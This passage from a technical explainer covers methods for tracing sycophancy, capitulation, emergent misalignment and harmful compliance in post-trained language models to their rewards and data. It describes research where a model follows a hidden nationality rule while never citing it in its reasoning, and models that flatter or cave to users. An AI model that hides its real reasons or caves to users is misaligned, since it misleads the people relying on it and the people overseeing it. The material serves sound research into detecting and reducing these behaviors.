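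*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the source of the memorized answers inside the network and attributes the gains to particular layers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and the model may have improved on some of these questions for another reason.

Part of the gain may also be recovery from a bad prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement only restored the score it had without that format. Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with meaningless Latin placeholder text, and accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues.

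Memorization and a poor prompt can explain why the model had so much room to improve, but not why training on random rewards improved it. Explaining that still requires either a bias in the updates or drift that happened to help.

### Does a stronger model gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose that what matters is how often the model is already right. Suppose c of the G responses in a group are correct. Compared with correct rewards, random ones cost the correct responses an average total advantage of

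c(G − c)/G.

In a group of 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards do less damage to stronger models and are more likely to improve them.

The formula supports only part of this. The loss is also 1.75 when only two responses are correct. And c(G − c)/G is the total advantage that correct rewards would have given the correct responses, so losing it leaves them with an average advantage of zero under random rewards, in strong and weak models alike. The argument can explain why a model that is usually right has steadier scores than one that is right half the time, but not why its scores should rise.

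The experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before the training broke down. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen. But Chen and colleagues report signs that both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 had seen MATH-500, so memorization may explain the gain. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little.

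### The same responses can affect two models differently

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the responses could by itself explain the gains. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and had each generate a set of responses to arithmetic word problems. They then assigned random rewards to the responses and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each pairing of checkpoint and set. Within each set, both checkpoints were trained on the same responses with the same rewards.

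| Source of responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set, so the gain depends on the state of the model being trained as well as on how many wrong answers happened to earn a reward.

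The run that reached 80.0% was atypical. It gained 66.5 points, which adds 4.2 points to the mean of the 16 runs, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards could greatly improve this model, but they usually did not.

The prompts also affected the results. Mao and colleagues took a later mid-training checkpoint, which solved 20.5% of the test problems, and trained it on prompts with random tokens in place of the question. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation in all 32 runs. Neither set of prompts contained a real problem, so the runs that kept the instruction can't have improved by recalling answers to their training questions. A control that used different prompts from the real training could therefore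 give a misleading baseline.

Mao and colleagues also compared checkpoints from across OLMo 2's training and describe three stages. Early on, after 34 billion tokens, the model was "dormant" and gained about half a point from either correct or random rewards. By the end of pretraining it was "receptive", gaining 79.5 points on average from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. Early in mid-training it became "autodidactic", or self-taught, gaining 26.8 points on average from random rewards. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain.

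The last label suggests a more stable ability than the data show. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a drop of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Mid-training also included problems similar to those in the test. Besides the reward, the runs with correct and random rewards differed in the weight of an extra term in the loss.

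These explanations are compatible with one another, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes the mechanism as contested and reports experiments in which a model learned nothing from rewards that carried no information. A laboratory can use the control without resolving the dispute, because a random-reward run includes all of these effects, but it can't reuse a baseline from another model or training recipe.

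### Applying the control to a behavior

These experiments mainly measured skill at specific tasks, so the method would have to be adapted to study sycophancy. It could be used to investigate the 11.7-point rise in agreement with users' opinions that Yang and colleagues measured during Olmo 3's RLVR stage. A laboratory could start from the released DPO checkpoint, run RLVR several times with the real reward and several times with random rewards, then give every resulting model the same sycophancy test.

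Shuffling the real rewards among the responses to the same prompt is a better control than replacing them with coin tosses. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will be correct 44% of the time, and the group will then have no effect on the weights. With fair coins, all 16 rewards would be the same only once in 32,768 groups, so the coins would cause updates on many prompts where real training causes none. Shuffling avoids this because each group keeps its own mix of rewards. The average update before clipping is still zero, as it is with coin tosses. Shuffling also works for a reward model that gives scores instead of zeros and ones.

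Here is an invented example with five runs of each kind.

| Reward | Change in agreement in each run (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Real | +16, +12, +21, +14, +17 | +16 |
| Shuffled | +6, +1, +9, +3, +6 | +5 |

The difference is 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16, so the laboratory can attribute about that much of the rise to information in the reward. The other 5 points would probably have occurred without it. All five shuffled runs moved upward, which suggests an update bias more than drift.

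The comparison should use all the runs, not just the best one, because choosing a run by its score is a form of selection. Mao and colleagues calculate that picking one of eight runs can introduce up to three bits of information about the correct answers, even if the training used none.

The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so ten runs of that size would take about 1,920 processor-hours. A smaller model would need less compute, but Mao and colleagues found that even neighboring checkpoints can respond differently.

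### What the difference includes

The 11 points in the example combine direct and indirect selection. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, models learned to follow hints because the hints were often right. Shuffling the rewards would remove the reason to follow them, but it would not show whether the original reward had favored following hints or being correct.

The difference between the two runs also includes later effects of the reward. Suppose a model agrees with users 40% of the time, and a real reward raises this to 60%. Agreement is now the more common response, so clipping may start to push the rate even higher. In the shuffled run, agreement stays near 40%, so the same clipping favors disagreement. Clipping would then account for part of the difference between the runs, but that part would not exist without the reward.

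One way to separate these effects is to store a set of responses, as Mao and colleagues did, and train one copy of the model on them with real rewards and another with shuffled rewards. Both copies learn from the same text throughout. This makes the result easier to interpret but less realistic, since in ordinary reinforcement learning a model keeps learning from its own new responses.

Random rewards may also change the model less than real ones, because their updates tend to cancel out. If any large change in a model's style makes it more agreeable, a run with shuffled rewards might not show this side effect. Control behaviors can help detect it, as can a run that rewards something simple and unrelated to agreement, such as putting the final answer in a box. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both random-reward and format-reward baselines, and testing more than one model family.

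Subtracting the random-reward result from the real-reward result becomes unreliable near 0% or 100%. If random rewards alone raise a habit to 95.6%, a real reward that strongly favors it can add at most 4.4 points. Comparing log-odds reduces this problem, but it is better to start from a checkpoint where the habit has more room to change.

### Shuffled labels for DPO

DPO has no separate reward to replace, but a laboratory could randomize the preference labels instead, tossing a coin for each pair of responses to decide which one to label as chosen. The prompts, responses and training settings would stay the same. This is a proposal based on the random-reward experiments, not a reported result.

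The mathematics differs slightly from that of random rewards. For each pair, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(m),

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The margin *m* is β times the difference between how much the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have risen since training began. If a coin decides the labels, *m* is equally likely to have either sign, and the average loss is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m).

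This is lowest when *m* is zero, as it is at the start of training, so the average update is zero at first. If the model later drifts toward one response in a pair, the average update pushes it back. Random rewards don't correct drift in this way unless the training includes a KL penalty.

Behavior could still change because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. Both could become less probable while responses outside the data became more probable. The control would measure how much this affects sycophancy.

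Blank and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, in which DPO raised capitulation from 12% to 32%, is a good candidate for a control with shuffled preference labels. They swapped the labels for part of the data, which reverses the information in them, whereas shuffling would remove it. If capitulation stayed near 12% with shuffled labels, the 20-point rise would depend on which responses had been labeled as chosen. If it rose to 20%, about 8 of those points would come from training on these pairs regardless of the labels.

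The laboratory should pass through the shuffled data only once, or draw new random labels for each pass, because a model that sees the same random labels repeatedly can memorize them. It should also use several different shuffles, for the same reason it uses several seeds. Even then, the result would not show which feature of the chosen responses encouraged capitulation, because shuffling removes the preference for all their features at once.

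## Removing data, reward terms or the behavior itself

A laboratory can find out which part of the rewards or data matters through ablation, which means removing one element and seeing what changes. Removing training examples or a reward term and then retraining tests whether the model needed it to acquire the behavior. Blocking the behavior, for example by making a model answer without writing out its reasoning, tests whether the behavior earns any reward.

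These tests can give different answers about the same behavior. Removing a thousand examples of flattery may change nothing if ten thousand others remain, even though flattery earns a high reward.

### Tracing a behavior to preference pairs

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced an unwanted behavior in OLMo 2 7B to particular pairs in its DPO data. Both the SFT and DPO checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time.

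The researchers collected 150 harmful requests that showed this pattern. For each one, they passed both checkpoints' responses through the SFT checkpoint, averaged its activations over each response, and calculated

behavior vector = activations for the DPO response − activations for the SFT response.

The probe is the average of the 150 vectors. Adding it to the SFT checkpoint's activations made that model comply with harmful requests too, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction. The probe therefore represents something that can produce the behavior.

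They then calculated a similar vector for every preference pair:

pair vector = activations for the chosen response − activations for the rejected response.

The cosine similarity between a pair vector and the probe measures how closely their directions match, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs were the reverse, so the data pushed the model both toward complying with such requests and toward refusing them.

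The ranking predicts which pairs cause the harmful responses, and retraining the model without those pairs tests the prediction. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the 378,000 total, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Harmful responses fell by 63% on 120 other requests from real conversations, while scores for mathematics and following instructions hardly changed. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by a language-model judge or a gradient-based method had less effect, although both methods did better than the probe at the smallest number of pairs removed.

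Swapping the labels on the highest-ranked pairs reduced the behavior by 78%. This larger effect overstates how much the original pairs contributed, because training on swapped pairs also teaches the model to refuse. Dropping all the pairs that included a response from any of four source models, out of the 20 that had written the data, reduced the behavior by 84%. Each of the researchers' ranking methods picked a different set of four models, and the 84% probably comes from the set that worked best, so a set chosen in advance might reduce the behavior less.

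### The random-removal control

Removing 30,000 pairs also shortens training by 8%, and a new run would differ somewhat from the old one anyway. Xiao and Aranguri therefore retrained the model after removing the same number of pairs at random. The effect of the pairs' content is

behavior rate after random removal − behavior rate after targeted removal.

Rosser and Lee's experiment in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* shows how much this control can matter. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then removed half of the mixture in different ways and measured how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers.

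| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky advice among those removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, a gradient-based estimate of influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

Removing examples chosen with EK-FAC seems to have reduced misalignment by 6.6 points compared with no removal. Removing random examples reduced it by 4.8 points, so only 1.8 points came from choosing which examples to remove.

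Random removal needs to be repeated, because its result depends on the seed and on which examples are removed. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 12 models for each filtering experiment, one for each combination of four sets of starting values for the new weights and three data orders.

### Redundant examples

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B SFT checkpoint on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate, and removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered it only to about 40%. But training on just a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set, so the small effect of removing a fifth of the data doesn't show that those examples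 mattered little.

Removing examples can leave a behavior unchanged because the examples are redundant. If 300 examples are enough to produce a behavior and the dataset contains 5,900, a laboratory could remove most of them without losing it. An ablation tests whether the model needs the removed examples when it still trains on the rest. To find out whether those examples could produce the behavior without the others, the laboratory has to train on them alone or add them to data that lacks the behavior.

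Some examples were more influential than others, however. Removing the 20% with the lowest estimated influence raised misalignment to nearly 55%. The most influential examples also differed between models. Filtering Olmo's data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model generally worked less well than using scores from Olmo itself, so a laboratory that chooses examples with a different model may remove the wrong ones.

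Rosser and Lee had even less success with broad habits that appear after SFT, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, or telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained a small version of the Olmo 3 SFT model on 25,000 examples and used several methods to rank the examples for each of seven habits. Removing the top 10% or 25% usually worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that ranked highest for that habit did not reduce it. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type either.

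The researchers favor inheritance over redundancy as the explanation. Olmo 3's mid-training data already included assistant conversations, so almost any SFT data might prompt the model to act like an assistant, with all the habits that involves. Training on coding problems alone brought out every habit to some extent except refusal, which was also the only one that filtering clearly reduced. When the researchers started from a checkpoint before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. An ablation that has no effect is therefore worth repeating from an earlier checkpoint. Inheritance or redundancy could also explain why Blank and colleagues failed to reduce capitulation by filtering Olmo 3's preference data.

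The small scale of the experiment makes modest effects hard to detect. Only 49% of the small model's answers were usable as assistant replies, compared with 98% for the released model. One removal seemed to work because it greatly reduced references to ethical theories, but that model had also lost the other habits and behaved much like the mid-training checkpoint. Those other habits served as control behaviors. Without measurements of them, a failed training run would have looked like a successful ablation.

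### Removing a reward term

Removing a reward term can reveal an influence that comparing checkpoints would miss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language-consistency reward that discourages a model from mixing languages in its reasoning. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency stayed stable with this reward and gradually declined without it. Checkpoints from the run with the reward would have shown no change, even though something in the training encouraged language mixing and the reward counteracted it.

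The test does not show what encouraged the behavior. The reward for correct answers is one candidate, since the model scored slightly lower on coding with the consistency reward, but drift or an update bias could also have contributed. Training without the consistency reward and with the remaining rewards shuffled would help separate these explanations.

A similar ablation in *Think Natively* (2025) points more clearly to indirect selection. A 1.5-billion-parameter multilingual model trained without the language reward answered every question in English and was more accurate than when trained with it. Presumably the model solved more problems in English, so the reward for correct answers also favored English.

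### What the GPT-4o rollback could not show

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In May, OpenAI instead blamed several changes that together weakened the primary reward, though it called this an early assessment. The changes involved memory, newer data and a reward based on users' clicks.

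The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it only allowed a comparison between a model with all of them and a model with none. In ChatGPT, a system prompt change confounded even that comparison. OpenAI made this change on Sunday night to reduce the problem quickly, and began the full rollback on Monday. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its release process at the time.

Suppose an update contains only two changes, the new feedback reward and a change to memory. The table gives invented sycophancy rates under three possible explanations.

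| | Neither change | Feedback reward only | Memory change only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds to the other | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Mostly a combined effect | 10% | 12% | 12% | 30% |
| Redundant causes | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A rollback lowers sycophancy from 30% to 10% in every row, so it can't distinguish between the rows. Removing only the feedback reward would lower the rate by 10 points in the first row, 18 in the second and none in the third. In the second row, removing only the memory change would also lower the rate by 18 points, so the two changes would appear to explain 36 points of a 20-point rise. In the third row, removing only the memory change would also have no effect, so neither change would appear to contribute to the rise.

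Testing each change alone has the opposite weakness. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, which in the second row would show a rise of only 2 points for each. The two outer columns and either middle one are enough to tell these rows apart. But real changes may contribute unequally, and then a laboratory needs all four versions to see whether they interact. Five changes would produce 32 versions, but a laboratory could learn a good deal from 12: the original model, the full update, each change alone, and the full update with each change removed.

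Adding or removing a reward term can also change the influence of the other terms. Suppose a model is trained using GRPO on a primary reward with a standard deviation of 1, and then a reward based on users' clicks is added that is uncorrelated with the first and has the same standard deviation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is now √2, so the primary reward's contribution to each advantage falls to 71% of what it was. If the primary reward had been discouraging sycophancy, sycophancy could rise even if users' clicks did not favor it.

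Shuffling the feedback reward among the responses to each prompt, while leaving the primary reward unchanged, could separate the effect of diluting the primary reward from the effect of users' preferences. The shuffled feedback would still dilute the primary reward but would contain no information about what users liked. Comparing this run with one that has no feedback reward would show the effect of dilution, and comparing it with one that uses the real feedback reward would show the effect of users' preferences. OpenAI has not described such a test for GPT-4o.

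### Blocking written reasoning

Written reasoning is easy to block because a tester can make the model begin its response with the final answer. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model wrote an analysis before each recommendation. After training, 99.5% of its recommendations followed the rule, but in its analyses it discussed income, age and employment and never gave nationality as a reason.

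*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) reports that when Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation immediately, the model followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original system prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the analyses are vestigial, because the model can usually decide without them.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. About half of the applicants were Canadian, so a model that guessed would follow the rule about 50% of the time. Without its analysis, the model kept only 48% of its advantage over guessing with the original prompt and 63% with the other prompt.

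Some of the loss probably came from the unfamiliar situation. The model wrote no analysis under either prompt, so the missing analysis can't explain the 7.7-point difference between the prompts. The original prompt asked for an analysis but the model had no opportunity to write one, which had never happened in training. The shorter prompt was also new to the model, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the remaining loss too.

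Another experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests almost the opposite. They took 1,200 analyses that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model make a new recommendation from the old analysis. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the analysis seemed to matter much more than the application. That share fell to 75% when the model could add to the analysis before deciding, and to 37% when it had only the first half of the analysis and wrote the rest itself.

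These results are compatible if nationality can affect the recommendation in two ways. Usually it affects the analysis first. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model treated a deficit of $1,090 as a minor concern for a Canadian and a serious risk for an American, and each recommendation followed from the analysis. Without an analysis, the model can use nationality directly, but less reliably. Because of this redundancy within the model, removing the analysis makes it look less important than it normally is. Swapping the applications may exaggerate how much the model depends on the analysis because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, the model had never needed to ignore an analysis that conflicted with the application.

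### What the loan model's reward selected

The reward included up to 0.5 points for using the required format, which had a section for reasoning, and up to 2 points for a correct recommendation. Training therefore directly selected for including that section, and would not necessarily have shortened or removed the analyses even if the model could partly do without them. A test that blocks a behavior should measure the whole reward, because accuracy alone would miss the format points.

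The content of the analyses is a better candidate for indirect selection. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that reinforcement learning strengthens any reasoning that accompanies a rewarded answer, whether or not it helped to produce the answer. Arditi and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on other rules, such as approving everyone whose income exceeded their expenses. After training, models tended to cite the relevant attribute as a reason more often if doing so had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. The changes were modest, and the correlation does not rule out that the reasoning affected the answers.

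### Illegible reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) studied 14 reasoning models and found that some wrote reasoning that readers could not follow. Accuracy fell by 53% when the models had to answer from only the legible parts, which suggests that the illegible text was useful. But when models answered the same questions many times, their more legible attempts were no more or less successful overall than their less legible ones.

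Whether a behavior contributes to a model's answers is a separate question from whether training selects for it. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time whether or not its reasoning is legible, and deleting the illegible parts lowers its accuracy to 19%. The deleted text contributed to the answers, but legible and illegible responses earn the same average reward, so a reward for correctness would not make illegible reasoning more common. The two results can differ because reinforcement learning compares complete responses that the model wrote, while deletion creates responses with gaps that the model would not normally write.

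In this example, the reward directly selects for working through the problem but is neutral toward the style. The illegible style could have spread through drift, an update bias, or a link to something else that earned reward. By contrast, removing the loan analyses did less damage than one might expect, but their content could still spread by accompanying correct answers. The size of the loss after an ablation is therefore a poor measure of selection.

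Some of the illegible text may not have come from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the study's test of DeepSeek-R1 through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The study's author accepted that faulty server settings had contaminated the R1 results, but thought the Qwen results were probably less affected. Before asking which part of training produced a behavior, it helps to check that the model still shows it on another server.

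### Resampling as an alternative to deletion

Having the model write the alternative itself can avoid unfamiliar text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, generated new continuations from a point partway through a model's reasoning and selected those with the property they wanted to study. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with this resampling. After a deletion, the model may also write the deleted step again a few sentences later, and resampling helps with this problem too.

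A laboratory could block capitulation in the same way, by drawing responses until it gets one that doesn't capitulate and scoring that one. Suppose 40% of responses capitulate and earn an average reward of 1.0, while the others average 0.8. The overall average is 0.88, and blocking capitulation lowers it to 0.80. The loss of 0.08 is the capitulation rate times the reward gap, so this test would add little to a reward audit. Blocking is more informative for a behavior such as reasoning, which can affect the rest of the response.

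### Behaviors that were useful earlier in training

A behavior that doesn't increase reward in the finished model may have increased it earlier in training. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) followed several models through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic. The models' reasoning grew longer as their accuracy rose, then became shorter. After training, the models performed about as well without reasoning as with it. The researchers conclude that reasoning helped the models learn tasks that they could later do without it.

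If this is right, blocking reasoning only at the end of training would miss the period when training directly selected for it. But the same pattern could occur if reasoning had never helped and had only accompanied the improvement. Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints can help distinguish these explanations. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this kind of comparison for a chess model that uses internal vectors, called latent thoughts, in place of written reasoning. Removing the thoughts reduced performance only slightly, and there was no sign in the same set of tests that the model relied on their content before or after reinforcement learning.

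A more direct test is to block the behavior throughout training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, once with written reasoning and once with immediate answers. They also measured how much each reasoning model's answers depended on what it had written. For this they cut the reasoning off after each token *k* and calculated

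causal importance = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where *p*ₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* tokens, *p*_T is its probability after all of them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. A score near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

The causal importance of the reasoning fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. It was partly carried over from before training, as tasks where it started high tended to end high (correlation 0.40). On tasks where the final reasoning had little causal importance and was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, the version that answered immediately ended about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

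For the first group of tasks, this is evidence against the scaffold explanation, because the model learned them at least as well without reasoning. The test also avoids unfamiliar inputs, since the researchers tested each version in the format it was trained on. Redundancy is still a problem, because a model that can't write out its reasoning may learn another way to earn the same reward. A small loss therefore shows that reasoning was unnecessary, but not that it added no reward in the original run.

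## Retraining with one ingredient changed

Ablations can be hard to interpret because removing an ingredient may also shorten the training or put the model in an unfamiliar situation. A lab can avoid both problems by replacing the ingredient with a different version and retraining from the same checkpoint. Suppose two runs share their starting checkpoint, prompts, settings and number of steps, and differ only in which model wrote the example responses. If the finished models differ by more than the usual variation between seeds, the responses caused the difference.

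Retraining with one ingredient changed gives the strongest kind of evidence about why a behavior changed. The main weakness of comparing successive checkpoints is that several ingredients usually change at once, and retraining avoids this. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes the same procedure for pretraining. Researchers take a saved checkpoint, alter the training text that came next, repeat the training up to a later checkpoint, and compare the result with the original model at that point.

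| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The labels "chosen" and "rejected" | Prompts, responses and objective | Whether the direction of the preference matters |
| The models that write the responses | Prompts and objective | Whether the behavior depends on the source of the responses |
| The objective | Prompts and chosen responses | Whether imitating good responses is enough, or the model must also learn from bad ones |
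| The dataset | Starting checkpoint and objective | How much the dataset contributes |
| The base model | Post-training data and method | How much the model brings from pretraining |

### Capitulation in Olmo 3

Blank and colleagues made most of these changes while studying capitulation in Olmo 3 7B. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After the model answered, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again", and the model answered again. They included only questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly at first, so differences in knowledge couldn't distort the comparison. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 questions met this condition, so the questions used were easier than usual.

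Capitulation rose from 12% to 32% during DPO and was 33% after RLVR. The DPO data consist of about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Another 125,000 came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

The researchers trained separate models from the SFT checkpoint on the two large parts of the data. Training on the GPT-judged pairs produced a capitulation rate of 21%. Training on the Qwen pairs produced 35%, or 38% in the paper's detailed results. When the Qwen labels were swapped, the rate was 0.6%. The original and swapped Qwen data contained the same prompts and responses, so the direction of the preference accounts for a difference of at least 34 points. Blank and colleagues report one run for each version, but seed variation is unlikely to explain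 a gap that large.

The model trained with swapped labels did not generally stand by its answers. It gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option, as in "No, the answer is B". Its accuracy on the full MMLU test was 39%, compared with 56% for the SFT checkpoint, partly because it had picked up Qwen3-0.6B's wordy style and often reached the length limit before answering.

Changing the objective showed that the rejected responses mattered too. Six alternatives to DPO that also use both chosen and rejected responses (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) produced rates of 32% to 45%. The top of that range is unreliable because nearly half of the second answers from one APO model contained no readable choice. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced a rate of 21%. This comparison is less controlled than the label swap because the SFT run also used a higher learning rate.

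### Fifteen pairs of teachers

A teacher is a model that writes training responses for another model, its student. Blank and colleagues suspected that students were learning the difference between their two teachers, and the mathematics of DPO gives a reason to expect this.

Suppose teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one. Someone who sees two responses to the same prompt, *y* and *y*′, without labels can work out the odds that *y* is the chosen one:

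odds = [p_C(*y*) × p_R(*y*′)] / [p_C(*y*′) × p_R(*y*)],

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher gives to a response. In a Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two rewards. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore

reward(*y*) = log(p_C(*y*) / p_R(*y*)).

A response earns a high reward if teacher C is much more likely than teacher R to write it. Blank and colleagues applied the same idea to behavior, using log(C's capitulation rate / R's capitulation rate) to predict the student's rate. Qwen3-32B (C) capitulated 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B (R) 0.6% of the time, so the logarithm for that pair is about 3.1.

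They trained 15 students from the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The prediction explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. The formula describes rewards for the prompts in the training data, which almost never include a user objecting to an answer, so it did not guarantee this result. The students must have generalized from other kinds of prompts.

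However, the fit depends heavily on one teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never capitulates, so its pairs have the most extreme ratios. Among the ten pairs that don't include it, R² calculated from the published rates is only about 0.2.

Larger teachers also tended to be more sycophantic, so the students might have been learning from a difference in quality largely unrelated to the teachers' sycophancy. The paper's detailed results list 16 pairs, including the original one. In 14 of them, capitulation rose above the SFT rate when the larger teacher wrote the chosen responses and fell when the smaller one did. Predicting the direction from which teacher was more sycophantic, instead of which was larger, is also correct in 14 pairs.

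Predictions based on the teachers' sycophancy and on their sizes disagree for only two combinations of teachers. The sycophancy prediction is right for the OLMo 2 models. The 7B model is more sycophantic than the 32B model, and choosing its responses raised the student's rate to 18%, while choosing the 32B model's responses left it at 12%. The size prediction is right for the Qwen3 models. The 4B model is slightly more sycophantic than the 14B model, but choosing its responses lowered the student's rate to 7%, while choosing the 14B model's responses raised it to 24%.

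The label swap therefore shows that the contrast between the responses caused the rise, but there is weaker evidence that the contrast did this by passing on the teachers' sycophancy. A better test would use two versions of the same large teacher, one fine-tuned to capitulate less, and check that their responses were otherwise equally good.

### No visible preference for agreement

Blank and colleagues then looked for the behavior in the preference data. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with several turns. A keyword search, followed by an automated check, found 11 pairs in which the user made a factual correction. In these, the user typically asked for an update to something the model had missed, and both responses complied.

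Training might instead have taught the model to agree with users in general, a habit that then carried over to cases where users objected. To test this, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether each response endorsed the user's view, without being told which response was chosen. It judged that 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones did. But when exactly one of the two responses endorsed the user's belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the belief was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. A reward audit on these prompts would have predicted less agreement with users' mistakes.

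The preference contrast thus caused the rise in capitulation, although the data contain no visible preference for agreement. Both can be true because the covariance between a behavior and its reward applies to one kind of prompt at a time, and the data had almost no prompts on which to measure it for capitulation. Updates on other prompts must have changed how the model responds to objections. This is best described as indirect selection, because training rewarded something that distinguishes the chosen responses, and capitulation increased along with it. In ordinary hitchhiking, the two traits occur together in the rewarded responses, but here the connection seems to lie inside the model.

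The researchers also tried and failed to find a small group of responsible pairs, including by filtering up to 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's probe method. They also tried logit-linear selection, which ranks pairs by how much a system prompt describing a behavior makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Their prompt told the model to give in to social pressure. With Olmo 3's usual training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-ranked Qwen pairs produced no more capitulation than training on 25,000 random ones.

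Training on random subsets of the Qwen pairs helps explain these failures:

| Random Qwen pairs used | Capitulation |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 18% |
| 50,000 | 27% |
| 75,000 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 33% |

The rate grew steadily with the amount of data, and 75,000 random pairs were enough to nearly match the released DPO model. Removing 60,000 pairs from 260,000 leaves at least 65,000 Qwen pairs, so the filter was unlikely to make a large difference unless some pairs had a far larger effect than others.

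Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had similar difficulty. Their language-model judge labeled fewer than 1% of the responses sycophantic, and more of these were rejected than chosen. They removed 30,000 pairs using a probe that was better at steering the model toward sycophancy, which reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. But the words that activated this probe most strongly looked much like those that activated a random probe, and had no clear connection with sycophancy.

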